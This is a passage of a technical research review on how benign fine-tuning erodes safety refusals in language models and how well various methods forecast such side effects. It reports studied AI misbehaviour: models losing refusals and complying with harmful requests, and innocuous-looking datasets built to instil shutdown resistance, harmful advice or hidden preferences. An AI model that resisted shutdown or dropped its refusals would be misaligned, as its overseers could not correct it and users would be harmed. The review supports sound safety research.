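They then split the training signal, y − p, in two. The target y contributes a "driving force", which depends on the fine-tuning data. The model's own probabilities p contribute a "rebound force", because training on any new answer pushes down whatever the model would otherwise have said. In the simplest case, where a step on one token moves only that token's logit, and by the same amount on every prompt, the rebound force is

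−q × (sum of squared token shares among safe answers) + (1 − q) × (the same sum among unsafe answers)

Suppose q is 0.9 and unsafe answers begin with any of ten equally likely tokens. If every refusal begins with the same token, the rebound is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If refusals begin with any of four equally likely tokens, the rebound is −0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.215. Using a single opening token for refusals therefore makes the push away from safety about four times as strong.

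To test this, Huang and colleagues gave base models safety training on four datasets, which ranged from one fixed refusal template to refusals in many styles. They then fine-tuned the models on either unsafe answers or Alpaca. Among equally safe models, those trained on narrower refusals lost their safety faster with both kinds of data. They describe this only as evidence consistent with their theory, because they could not measure the forces themselves. The hardest part of the forecast is how much a training step on an Alpaca example changes the model's response to a harmful request, and the theory's simplest case assumes that it changes that response as much as the response to the example itself.

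The two forces also work in the other direction. Models that had learned to misbehave returned to normal after a few steps on benign data. They then relearned the misbehaviour faster than models that had been trained on it for less time, even though Huang and colleagues chose models that behaved similarly before the relearning.

### The Alignment Instability Condition

In February 2026, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argued that first-order reasoning gives false reassurance about erosion. They wanted to explain how harmless fine-tuning could damage safety even if its first gradient step avoids every weight direction that matters for safety. Their argument needs four assumptions:

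1. The starting model is optimal for the safety skill. They define a skill by a distribution of ideal answers and measure damage as the fall in the average log-probability of those answers. If the model already matches the ideal distribution, no small weight change can raise this average, so its gradient is zero. The first-order change in the safety loss vanishes, and damage begins as ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the Fisher information matrix.
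2. Sensitivity is concentrated. F has a few large eigenvalues, so only movement in a few weight directions does much damage.
3. The first gradient of the fine-tuning loss, g, has almost no component in these sensitive directions.
4. Curvature bends the path into them. As the weights move, the gradient itself changes, at a rate that depends on Hg, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. The part of Hg in the sensitive directions, weighted by the square root of F, has a length of at least γ.

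Concentrated sensitivity, an initially harmless gradient and the bending of the path together make up what they call the Alignment Instability Condition.

The fourth-power law follows from a Taylor expansion. Let t be training time, meaning the number of steps multiplied by a very small learning rate. The weight change is then

Δθ = −tg + ½t²Hg + smaller terms

The −tg term has no component in the sensitive directions, so the movement there comes from the next term and has a weighted length of at least about ½γt². The damage is half the square of this length, or at least about γ²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. If the first gradient had pointed partly into the sensitive directions, the movement would have grown in proportion to t and the damage in proportion to t², so doubling the time would only have quadrupled the damage.

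The proof has a gap. Its lower bound on the damage subtracts an error term that may be as large as a constant times t³. Early in training, when t is small, t³ is much larger than t⁴ (100 times larger at t = 0.01), so the bound can be negative where the law is supposed to hold. Any small overlap left in the first gradient is also a problem, because its effect grows with t and at the very start is larger than a drift that grows with t².

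Even if the safety outputs do not respond to first-order movement along g, they can change at order t² because the path bends into sensitive directions or because the outputs themselves curve along g. These two effects can add up or cancel, which is another reason why γ alone cannot guarantee damage. A linearised model includes the bending of the path but not the curvature of the outputs.

### Linearising the loss and linearising the model

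Springer and colleagues conclude that first-order methods cannot detect this kind of erosion. This is true of a first-order approximation of the safety loss, which predicts no damage because the loss has zero slope at its minimum. But a first-order approximation of the model can still predict damage, because the forecaster uses it to compute the new outputs and then puts those into the original, curved loss. For example, if the output of a linear model starts on target and moves by 0.1, a loss of half the squared error rises from 0 to 0.005.

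The matrices in the argument do not require a nonlinear model either. The Fisher matrix contains only first derivatives of the model's log-probabilities. For a linear model trained with squared loss, H is J(X)ᵀJ(X), which is not zero.

The following counterexample is this report's own, not Springer and colleagues'. A linear model has two weights and two training outputs, with Jacobians (1, 1) and (2, −1), and both outputs must rise by 1. A safety output has the Jacobian (0, 1) and starts on target, so its squared loss is half the square of the change in the second weight.

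The first gradient step goes in the direction (1, 1) + (2, −1) = (3, 0), which leaves the second weight unchanged and so appears safe. But the only weight change that fits both training outputs is (2/3, 1/3), since 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 and 4/3 − 1/3 = 1. By the end of training, the safety output has moved by 1/3.

The two training examples initially push the second weight equally hard in opposite directions. The weights therefore start moving along (3, 0), which raises the output with Jacobian (1, 1) at a rate of 3 and the output with Jacobian (2, −1) at a rate of 6. After a short time t, the remaining errors are about 1 − 3t and 1 − 6t, so the pushes no longer cancel. The second weight grows at a rate of (1 − 3t) − (1 − 6t) = 3t and reaches 1.5t². The safety loss is half the square of this weight, or 1.125t⁴, which is Springer and colleagues' law with γ = 3.

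| Training time t | Change in second weight | Approximation 1.5t² | Growth in safety loss if t doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00015 | 0.00015 | 15.3 times |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 10.4 times |
| 0.2 | 0.039 | 0.060 | 7.2 times |
| 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.375 | 3.3 times |

By t = 0.1 the training loss has fallen by more than half, so even in this model the fourth-power law describes only the beginning of the run.

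A forecast from a single gradient misses the drift. The kernel values between the safety output and the training outputs are 1 and −1, so the two effects cancel when the errors are equal. Multiplying the first step by any number of steps still gives zero. The full kernel solution weights the two examples by 4/9 and 1/9, and correctly predicts a change of 4/9 − 1/9 = 1/3. A fourth-power onset would therefore be evidence against methods that score each example by its first step alone, such as the risk scores in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, but not against a linear forecast of the whole run.

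Springer and colleagues argue that removing the sensitive part of the gradient gives only temporary protection unless one keeps updating the sensitive directions. In a linear model these directions never change, so removing the same component at every step protects the safety output permanently, but the model fits the training data less well. In the example, with the second weight frozen, the best compromise raises the two training outputs by 0.6 and 1.2 instead of 1 and 1. Such a defence can fail only if the Jacobian on the safety prompts changes during training, which requires the model to be nonlinear. The fourth-power law does not establish whether this happens.

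*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* fine-tunes Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on a mixture of narrow data and pretraining data, then trains it on pretraining data alone. At each step of this second stage, it splits the change in the fine-tuning loss into first-order and second-order parts. The second-order part matters more when the mixture contained more narrow data, so curvature can erase a learned behaviour even when the fine-tuning and pretraining gradients do not conflict. This rules out a straight-line forecast of the loss, but does not show how well a linearised model would have done.

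The loss can be close to linear away from a minimum. In *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026), the median loss for each model followed the first-order prediction along the gradient up to the largest step tested.

### The Overlap Score experiments

Springer and colleagues tested whether movement in the sensitive directions predicts which datasets do damage. They measured harm only at the end of training, so they did not test the fourth-power law on a real model. They computed gradients on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and used random projection to compress the gradients to 4,096 numbers for each weight matrix, from which they estimated that matrix's F. The Overlap Score of a fine-tuned model is vᵀFv, where v is the weight change after the same projection.

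Springer and colleagues call the Overlap Score first-order, and it does come from a linearised model. Multiplying the gradient of a safe answer's log-probability by the weight change gives the predicted change in that log-probability. The Overlap Score is the average of the squared predictions over the safe answers, apart from errors introduced by random projection. But squaring removes the sign, so extra safety training that strengthens refusals could score as highly as training that destroys them. Scoring each matrix separately also leaves out cases where changes in two matrices reinforce or cancel each other.

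They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets, both with LoRA and by updating all the weights. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, full | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries (SamSum) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
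| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 random mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected as risky | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Reckless advice on finance | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad advice on medicine | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the bad advice and the openly harmful answers had clearly higher Overlap Scores than the benign datasets, but a developer could have spotted these datasets by reading them. The risky selection from Alpaca is harder to spot because it looks ordinary. It raised LLaMA's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70, yet its score did not clearly stand out from those of benign data. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the random projection or the variety of topics in Alpaca may explain this. On Qwen, ordinary mathematics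 problems did nearly as much damage as bad medical advice, although Springer and colleagues describe the overlap of the benign datasets as substantially lower.

With LoRA, the score showed no clear relation to harm. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, which would make a Fisher matrix from the starting model less reliable. They also state that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but LLaMA's rating went from 1.11 to 1.10 after LoRA training on either summaries or mathematics. Meeting the condition evidently does not make damage inevitable for every dataset and training method.

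The paper proposes using the score to assess risk before deployment. The score can be computed without a set of harmful test requests, but it requires the finished weight change, so a developer has to fine-tune the model first. By then, running the model on 520 harmful requests would measure the risk more directly.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The assumption that the starting model is optimal is doubtful for the chat models people fine-tune. Cao and colleagues found that Ministral-8B complied with 24.3% of harmful requests before any further training. Guo and colleagues' extra safety training removed the last harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which suggests that its safety loss was not yet at a minimum. Fine-tuning can also improve safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four chat models on harmless tasks, and one of them, a 4-billion-weight Qwen model that started out fairly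 harmful, became safer. Springer and colleagues' damage formula cannot produce this result because ½ΔθᵀFΔθ is never negative.

They offer a weaker version of the assumption, in which the damage need only be at least ½ΔθᵀFΔθ minus a small cubic term. This version still requires the safety loss to have zero slope at the starting weights, because otherwise a short enough step downhill would reduce the loss and break the inequality. One could make the assumption true by defining the starting model's own answers as ideal, but then any change to those answers would count as damage, including a more polite refusal.

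The quadratic approximation can still be useful. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compared the pretraining loss measured after fine-tuning on code with a second-order prediction of that loss. The prediction was close at small fine-tuning learning rates but increasingly overestimated the loss at large ones. The prediction used the measured weight change, so this check was also made after training.

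There is better evidence that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. The eigenvalues in Springer and colleagues' estimate fell off sharply in every type of weight matrix. Some of this drop comes from the method, since 100 gradients can span at most 100 of the 4,096 dimensions. But Guo and colleagues used the same method to compare refusals with science questions and found a difference. The largest eigenvalue accounted for 49% of the sum of each matrix's 64 largest eigenvalues for refusals, and 27% for science questions. The estimated number of important directions differed less, at 8 for refusals and 11 for science questions.

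The wording of refusals may explain part of this concentration. Labunets uses stable rank to measure how varied a set of refusal openings is, and proves that it equals one divided by the share of refusals that begin with the most common first token. The stable rank is 1 if every refusal begins with the same token, and 4 if refusals are split equally among four first tokens. Examples that all raise the probability of the same token tend to have similar gradients, so a low-dimensional safety structure could come partly from repetitive training data.

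A few sensitive directions would be easier to protect if they affected only safety. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for such directions in five models and found that the subspaces that amplified safe behaviour also amplified useful behaviour. Springer and colleagues' argument requires that fine-tuning on harmless tasks initially avoids the sensitive directions, and this finding makes that less plausible.

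Nobody seems to have measured whether the first gradient avoids the sensitive directions in these runs, and Springer and colleagues say the curvature term still takes too much compute to calculate. The timing of the damage gives some indirect evidence. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, Cao and colleagues found that harmful compliance had risen 9 points after 25 of 200 steps, out of a final rise of 22 points. Growth with the fourth power of time would have produced about 0.005 points by then, and steady growth about 2.75. The comparison is rough, because Springer and colleagues measure loss rather than compliance, and their law covers only an early period of unspecified length. But the damage came much sooner than one would expect if the first steps were safe.

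The damage can reverse later in training. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' runs, harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the data and then fell, and both models with 8 billion weights ended about as safe as they started. These measurements are flawed, however, because models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions began to answer harmful requests with a single letter or word, and the automatic judge labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe.

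### A persistent direction of reversion

If harmless datasets with little in common all weaken refusals, they may push the model in a shared direction. Poppi and Lukas (2026) propose in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* that this direction leads back towards the dominant behaviour created by the long early phase of training. On their account, safety training moves the model only a short way from that behaviour, and later updates tend to undo the movement.

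Researchers defined a reversion direction from the model's training history and compared it with how the model's activations shifted during fine-tuning. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.429 after the first update and 0.647 by step 20. In all 24 combinations of run and step, it was higher than for 99% of random directions. When the researchers blocked movement along the reversion direction, the rate of harmful answers after 100 steps was 8.5%, compared with 19.0% without the block, with little loss in task performance.

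The high cosine after a single update suggests that the starting gradients already contain much of the reversion, which is encouraging for a linear forecast. This result also fits poorly with the idea that the first step avoids whatever matters for safety. However, Poppi and Lukas measured activations, whereas Springer and colleagues' sensitive directions are in weight space, so both results could be right.

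Random directions are a weak baseline because fine-tuning changes activations in structured ways, such as towards a particular answer format, and many such shifts would stand out from random ones. The blocking experiment is stronger evidence because it changed behaviour. Poppi and Lukas do not claim to have found the only direction that matters for safety. A common drift would fit Hunter and colleagues' finding that other traits also shifted in characteristic ways whatever the training target.

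Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*AsFT*) subtracted the weights of an unaligned model from those of an aligned one to get an alignment direction, and found that changes perpendicular to it quickly damaged safety. A forecast that tracked only movement back towards the base model, which can also damage safety, would miss the damage from these perpendicular changes.

### Curvature drift in the late layers

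In September 2026, Guo and colleagues offered a different explanation, that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the step between recognising a harmful request and refusing it by making the last layers more sensitive. They estimated the Fisher matrix for refusals separately for each weight matrix and used its largest eigenvalue to measure sharpness, meaning how strongly a small weight change can affect a refusal. Safety training had reduced sharpness by roughly a factor of 100 in most layers. Training on 100 harmless examples reduced it further in the middle layers but raised it by a factor of 11.2 in an output matrix of the last layer. The corresponding rise for science questions was only a factor of 1.2.

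Fine-tuning did not seem to erase the model's tendency to refuse. When Guo and colleagues decoded the activations layer by layer, the signal for refusing still grew through the later layers, but the signal for complying grew more. Starting the answer with "I'm sorry" cut the rate of harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with the most safety training, without changing its weights. Cao and colleagues found that a linear classifier trained on the original model's activations could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests in all 138 of their fine-tuned models.

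The evidence that the last layer is responsible is weaker. Guo and colleagues copied the last layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. But the logits are computed almost directly from these activations, so copying them would restore the margin wherever in the network the damage had occurred. Cao and colleagues found that models with weakened refusals began to differ from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, and in five of eight models the difference was visible by the halfway point. Most of their runs used LoRA on the attention layers, whereas Guo and colleagues updated all the weights, which may explain some of the disagreement. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach and colleagues, 2026) bases a repair method on geometry that the original and fine-tuned models share.

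The rise in sharpness may also be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. The gradient of a refusal's log-probability shrinks as the model becomes more certain to refuse, roughly in proportion to one minus the refusal's probability, and the Fisher matrix depends on the square of the gradient. If fine-tuning lowers the probability of a refusal from 90% to 66.5%, this factor alone raises the sharpness 11.2 times, even in a model whose logits are exactly linear in its weights. The same effect would also explain why safety training had made the model look so much flatter. But it would raise the sharpness in every layer, and the middle layers became flatter, so some of the logits' slopes must have changed too.

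If sharpness were the cause, training that favours flat regions of the loss should protect refusals. Guo and colleagues tested one such method, ASAM. After 100 Alpaca examples, it reduced the rate of harmful answers from 63.6% to 32.7% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 75.4% to 63.3% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After 5,000 examples, the rate for Qwen was 60.3% with ASAM and 57.9% without it, and the rate for Llama was 68.5% with ASAM and 71.2% without it.

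These runs damaged general performance as well as refusals. Ordinary full fine-tuning on the 100 examples lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. With 5,000 examples, it fell to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. These updates may be too large for any approximation around the starting weights to predict their effects, whichever layers the damage comes from.

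## How the linear forecast compares with other predictors

A linear forecast is worth making only if it predicts better than methods that need less compute, such as fine-tuning a different model first or asking a language model to read the data. No study appears to have tested all of these methods on the same runs, but several have measured how well the alternatives predict.

### Spillover between 24 traits

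In the broadest comparison, from October 2026, Hunter and colleagues tried to strengthen 24 traits, one at a time, in three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They used four methods: a system prompt (a standing instruction), eight examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning that rewarded a judge's score for the trait. They did not use every method on every model. A language model then scored the answers from 0 to 100 on every other trait. Hunter and colleagues converted these scores to log-odds before measuring the change, so that large effects near 0 or 100 would not look small.

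The best predictor of spillover from supervised fine-tuning was the same fine-tuning on the other two models, with a rank correlation of 0.71. System prompts, which require no training, reached 0.58. Examples in the prompt reached 0.67 on the base model but only 0.16 on Qwen3.5-9B. Claude Opus 5.5, working from the trait definitions and test questions, reached about 0.35, and the models' predictions about themselves reached 0.24.

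Claude did about equally well (0.32) when told to assume that traits go together in models as they do in people. That assumption failed badly for cooperation. It implied that a model trained to cooperate would become kinder and less willing to do harm, but compliance with harmful requests rose in all three models.

The study includes no gradient or kernel predictor, so nobody knows where a linear forecast would rank on these data. A correlation of 0.71 leaves some room for improvement, and a linear forecast might do better because part of the spillover was specific to each model and the forecast uses that model's own gradients. But Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of what looks specific to a model may be random variation between runs.

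### Drift

The drift predictor does not use the training target. To predict how training on trait A will change trait B, it takes the average change in B when the same model was trained on each of the other traits. Its predictions also gave a rank correlation of 0.58. Whichever trait it was trained on, Qwen3.5-9B tended to refuse fewer harmful requests, show less care for the user and claim more often to be sentient.

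Qwen3.5-9B drifted back towards its base model. Across the 24 traits, its drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the base model's scores minus the tuned model's. Part of this is a general pull towards the middle of the scale, but the correlation was still 0.72 after Hunter and colleagues controlled for the starting scores. Poppi and Lukas describe a similar reversion for safety training.

The training texts may also contribute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the example answers, so models trained on any of the datasets learned some of Claude's habits along with the intended trait. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on ordinary answers written by three other models. Its traits moved clearly towards the answer-writing model's traits for two of the three (correlations of 0.90 and 0.71), but for the third the match was no closer than chance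 would explain (0.38).

A linear model can produce drift. Suppose fine-tuning on trait A changes the weights by c + d_A, where c is the same for every dataset. An output with Jacobian J then changes by Jc + Jd_A, and Jc is the drift. A gradient forecast could predict the drift before anyone had fine-tuned the model, which an average of past runs cannot do.

But a gradient forecast could also score well by predicting only the drift. To rule this out, one could subtract the average over all datasets from both the forecast and the measured change, then check whether the remainders still agree.

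### Is spillover symmetric?

Hunter and colleagues also checked whether the effect of training trait B on trait A predicts the effect of A on B. They do not relate this to the tangent kernel, but it can serve as an indirect test of first-order theory. Suppose training follows the gradient of a trait's own average score, s_A. A small step with learning rate η changes the score of trait B by

η ∇s_B · ∇s_A

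Swapping A and B gives the same number, so the two effects should be equal.

Reinforcement learning comes close to this condition because its reward is the score itself. Supervised fine-tuning follows the gradient of the log-probability of example answers, which contain much besides the trait. For example, suppose ∇s_A is (1, 0) and ∇s_B is (0.6, 0.8). A step of η times either gradient raises the other trait's score by 0.6η. If the example answers for both traits share a writing style that adds (0, 0.5) to the training gradient, training on A raises B's score by 1.0η, while training on B still raises A's by 0.6η.

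The measured spillover fits this reasoning. The forecast from the mirror-image effect had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the actual spillover for reinforcement learning and 0.18 for supervised fine-tuning. However, the link to first-order theory is an inference that the experiment was not designed to test.

Three problems could hide symmetry in these results, but it is not clear that any of them would make reinforcement learning look more symmetric than it is. If the runs used Adam, the kernel would be asymmetric even for reinforcement learning. Traits already near the top of their scale can hardly rise, and although Hunter and colleagues left out the clearest cases of this saturation, milder ones remain. The reinforcement learning runs also stopped early once the reward was high enough, so some traits received more training than others, and unequal training gives unequal effects even in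 an exactly linear model.

Other explanations don't involve gradients. Two traits with overlapping definitions would affect each other under almost any theory. Drift is asymmetric because it depends on the affected trait but not on the target, so stronger drift in supervised fine-tuning could hide the same overlap there. The forecasts also differed slightly, because those for seven traits in supervised fine-tuning could use extra runs that had lowered the trait. Repeating the test with the drift removed would help separate these explanations.

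### Distance in the starting model's activations

In August 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* tested a different way to predict which prompts will change. Its simple rule is that fine-tuning on bad data does the most damage on prompts that the starting model represents similarly to the training prompts. The tests covered 12 combinations of six models, with 14 to 32 billion weights, and four datasets: insecure code and reckless advice on medicine, finance and sports.

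For each combination, the researchers recorded the starting model's activations at the last token of every training prompt and averaged them to get a centroid. They then measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) from this centroid to each of 822 test prompts, which were real users' requests that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. After fine-tuning, a judge rated the answers. Prompts closer to the centroid tended to receive more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Before fine-tuning the correlation was only −0.07, so the prompts near the centroid were not simply the ones that were already risky.

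The researchers calculated these correlations after sorting the prompts by distance and averaging the ratings in groups of up to 20. They reported the best layer for each model, although many other layers also worked. Averaging reduces noise, which strengthens the correlation. If the noise is independent between prompts, a correlation of about −0.23 for single prompts is enough to give −0.73 for groups of 20. The distance may therefore be much better at finding risky kinds of prompt than at judging any one prompt.

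Distance also failed to predict the effect of small changes in wording. When the researchers paraphrased eight standard questions or added random tokens to them, the harmfulness of the answers varied a great deal, but its correlation with distance was between −0.23 and 0.07. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's ratings did better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75, but a developer can fit one only after training.

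A more basic limitation is that the centroid depends on the training prompts and not on the answers. Two datasets with the same prompts would get identical forecasts even if one had harmful answers and the other had harmless ones. The method can predict where training will have the strongest effects, but not whether those effects will be good or bad.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (June 2026) uses a more flexible predictor, a regression on the squared projections of each prompt's activation onto 150 random directions. On prompts left out of the fit, it reduced the typical error from about 24–27 points out of 100 to 16–21. It needs scores from the fine-tuned model, so it can extend a partial test to more prompts but cannot forecast results before fine-tuning.

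Another measurement, which doesn't require these scores, is how much of each test prompt's activation lies within the 128 main directions of the training prompts' activations. At layer 32 of 64, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in how closely the later shift on the test prompt resembled the shifts on the training prompts, compared with about 3% for random directions. At the last layer, the overlap explained only 26%. All these results come from LoRA runs on two versions of one 32-billion-parameter model.

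### Activation similarity inside the tangent kernel

The tangent kernel suggests why these methods work. Its final-layer part, Tomihari and Sato's P, depends on how similar the activations of two inputs are. If only that layer learns, a gradient step on a training example u changes the logits on another prompt o by

η (h(o) · h(u)) (y − p(u))

where h is the activation that enters the layer and y − p(u) is the training signal. If many training examples have similar training signals, their effects add up to a multiple of h(o) · h̄, where h̄ is the average of h(u), so comparing a prompt with the centroid is roughly what the kernel would do.

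The match with the experiments is closest for middle layers, where this formula does not apply directly. But a similar product appears there too. For a weight matrix deeper in the network, the contribution of each pair of tokens to the kernel is

(h(o) · h(u)) (δ(o) · δ(u))

where h is now the input to that matrix and δ is the gradient of the output with respect to what the matrix produces. Comparing activations captures the first factor and ignores the second, so it is a partial version of the kernel at every layer. It may work because prompts with similar activations often have similar values of δ as well, but neither study measured that.

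The kernel uses inner products, which grow with the length of the vectors, whereas the cosine ignores length. This difference matters for one model in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Gemma-3-27B fine-tuned on insecure code, whose activations varied a lot in length but very little in direction. Straight-line distance mostly measured length, and prompts with longer activations received more harmful answers, so the correlation had the wrong sign. The kernel would have predicted the correct sign, because longer activations have larger inner products. Raw input distance failed in a similar way in Awasthi and colleagues' small models, where inputs further from the training data were longer and changed more.

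*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) derives the link between gradients and activations in the opposite direction, starting with a gradient formula for how much a training example pushes a model's activations along a chosen direction, such as one associated with evil answers. The formula contains the kernel between the training example and a test prompt. Replacing that kernel with the identity matrix leaves a score that depends only on the training example. A further approximation reduces this score to the difference between the activations for the training answer and for the model's own answer, projected onto the chosen direction.

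Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with this shortcut, the projected difference, and 57 seconds with a still simpler version, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions. Kowal and colleagues then removed the highest-scoring examples from four datasets and retrained Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the examples chosen by the full gradient formula reduced evil answers most, but the shortcuts did about as well as influence functions in many cases. The shortcuts set the kernel to the identity, which discards the information about which prompts will change, so they can rank training examples but not off-target prompts.

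Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, use activations to predict behaviour directly. They average the starting model's activations over the training data, add a multiple of this average while the model answers test questions, and take its answers as the forecast. They tested this on innocent-looking datasets that secretly taught a preference, such as for pandas or for Ronald Reagan:

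| Favourite named | Starting Qwen3-14B | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast was good for two preferences, far too small for Reagan and in the wrong direction for New York. Even these results overstate the forecast's accuracy, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of multiples and reported the best result. A developer who did not know the outcome could not have chosen the multiple that way.

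### Language models that read the dataset

Another way to predict the effects of fine-tuning is to have a language model read the training data, which requires no access to the weights. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Forecasting* with more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception and sycophancy. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase a given failure by a statistically significant amount, and by more than benign fine-tuning does. The comparison with benign fine-tuning removes some of the credit a forecaster could get for predicting drift that benign fine-tuning also causes.

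Leading language models forecast failures poorly when given a description of the target model and 100 training examples. Chen and colleagues report the AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the failure appeared than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. The 17 language models they tried scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and the target models scored 0.45 when forecasting their own behaviour. A model fine-tuned on past outcomes scored 0.68.

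In the paper's best method, a language model investigates the dataset and writes a report. A second step scores how coherently the data push towards the failure in question and how broadly they push towards misbehaviour of any kind. A logistic regression combines these two scores with how often that failure appeared in earlier runs and how often the starting model already shows it. The method reached 0.80 on models and datasets not used to fit the regression. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.785 when given the same four numbers, so most of the improvement came from the numbers rather than the regression.

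The regression's probabilities were also more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.134 compared with 0.206 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its advantage over a constant forecast was smaller, since about 22% of the test cases ended in failure and predicting 22% every time would have given an error of about 0.17. The outcomes come from multiple-choice questions, and when Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to clean up a training set, the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

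Reading the training data is least useful when the data look harmless. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (November 2026) published 6,575 small datasets that resemble ordinary training data but cause one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or encouraging drunk driving. They found these datasets by fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B on many candidates and keeping those that increased the behaviour.

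Twenty-one machine learning researchers then guessed the effects of datasets drawn from a set of 64. They named a behaviour that the dataset caused 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 86% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets caused several behaviours. Even the model's score is less impressive than it looks, because answering "resistance to shutdown" every time would have scored 67%, more than the researchers did. When the answer had to be the behaviour that the dataset was built to cause, the model scored 57% and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

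Across the whole collection, three language models all failed to identify the intended behaviour for 20% of the datasets, even though they had the eight options to choose from. Larger models were not reliably better. These figures probably understate how well language models would do on ordinary data, because the search favoured datasets whose effects other language models had failed to predict. On the other hand, every dataset had a side effect, so the models never had to identify one without a side effect.

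Fine-tuning another model worked better here too. Of the 6,575 datasets, 72% also caused their behaviour in all five other models that Ye and colleagues tried, and 82% did so in Qwen3-14B, which is eight times larger than the model used in the search. Among the datasets whose effects none of the three language models predicted, 53% caused their behaviour in all five other models. A trial run on a small model can therefore reveal effects that careful reading misses, though less reliably for the most surprising datasets.

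One of the search methods relies on a first-order forecast. Ye and colleagues trained a language model to rewrite ordinary training answers, and rewarded each rewritten example according to how much one fine-tuning step on it would raise the log-probability margin between answers that showed the target behaviour and neutral ones. This consistently produced natural-looking datasets that changed what Qwen3-1.7B wrote, so gradients can reveal effects on off-target prompts that readers overlook. The result does not show how often the gradient forecasts were right, because they selected the best version of the rewriting model and discarded datasets that did not work.

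*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also found that gradients did better than reading the data. It ranked examples of bad advice by approximate influence functions and by a rubric for features such as how wrong and how assertive each answer was. Retraining on the examples chosen by influence changed misalignment more effectively than retraining on those chosen by the rubric. The most influential examples differed between models, which suggests that gradients contain information about a particular model that reading the data could not provide.

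### Access, cost and accuracy

The table includes Nadaf's correlation between gradient readings at the first training step and later changes in margins because it is the closest existing test of a linear forecast on safety-related prompts.

| Predictor | What it needs | Main cost | What it predicts | Tested accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning on other models (Hunter and colleagues) | Other models and the training data | A run on each other model | Spillover between traits | Rank correlation 0.71 |
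| System prompt (Hunter and colleagues) | Ability to instruct the model | Sampling and judging answers | Spillover between traits | Rank correlation 0.58 |
| Average drift (Hunter and colleagues) | Results of other runs on the same model | Almost none once these exist | Spillover between traits | Rank correlation 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Hunter and colleagues) | Trait definitions and test questions | A few model calls | Spillover between traits | Rank correlation about 0.35 |
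| Self-prediction (Hunter and colleagues) | Ability to question the model | A few model calls | Spillover between traits | Rank correlation 0.24 |
| Activation distance (*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*) | Activations and training prompts | One pass per prompt | Harmfulness for groups of prompts | Rank correlation −0.73 |
| Regression on activations (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*) | Activations and some scores after training | The fine-tuning run and a partial test | Harmlessness for each prompt | 22% to 52% of variation |
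| Added activations (Wang and colleagues) | Ability to change activations | 10% to 27% of the fine-tuning time | Rate of a behaviour | Right direction for 3 of 4 preferences |
| Language model reading examples (Chen and colleagues) | 100 training examples | One model call | Whether a failure will increase | AUROC 0.48 to 0.65 |
| Reading combined with past results (Chen and colleagues) | The dataset, a test of the starting model and many past runs | Several model calls once past runs exist | Whether a failure will increase | AUROC 0.80 |
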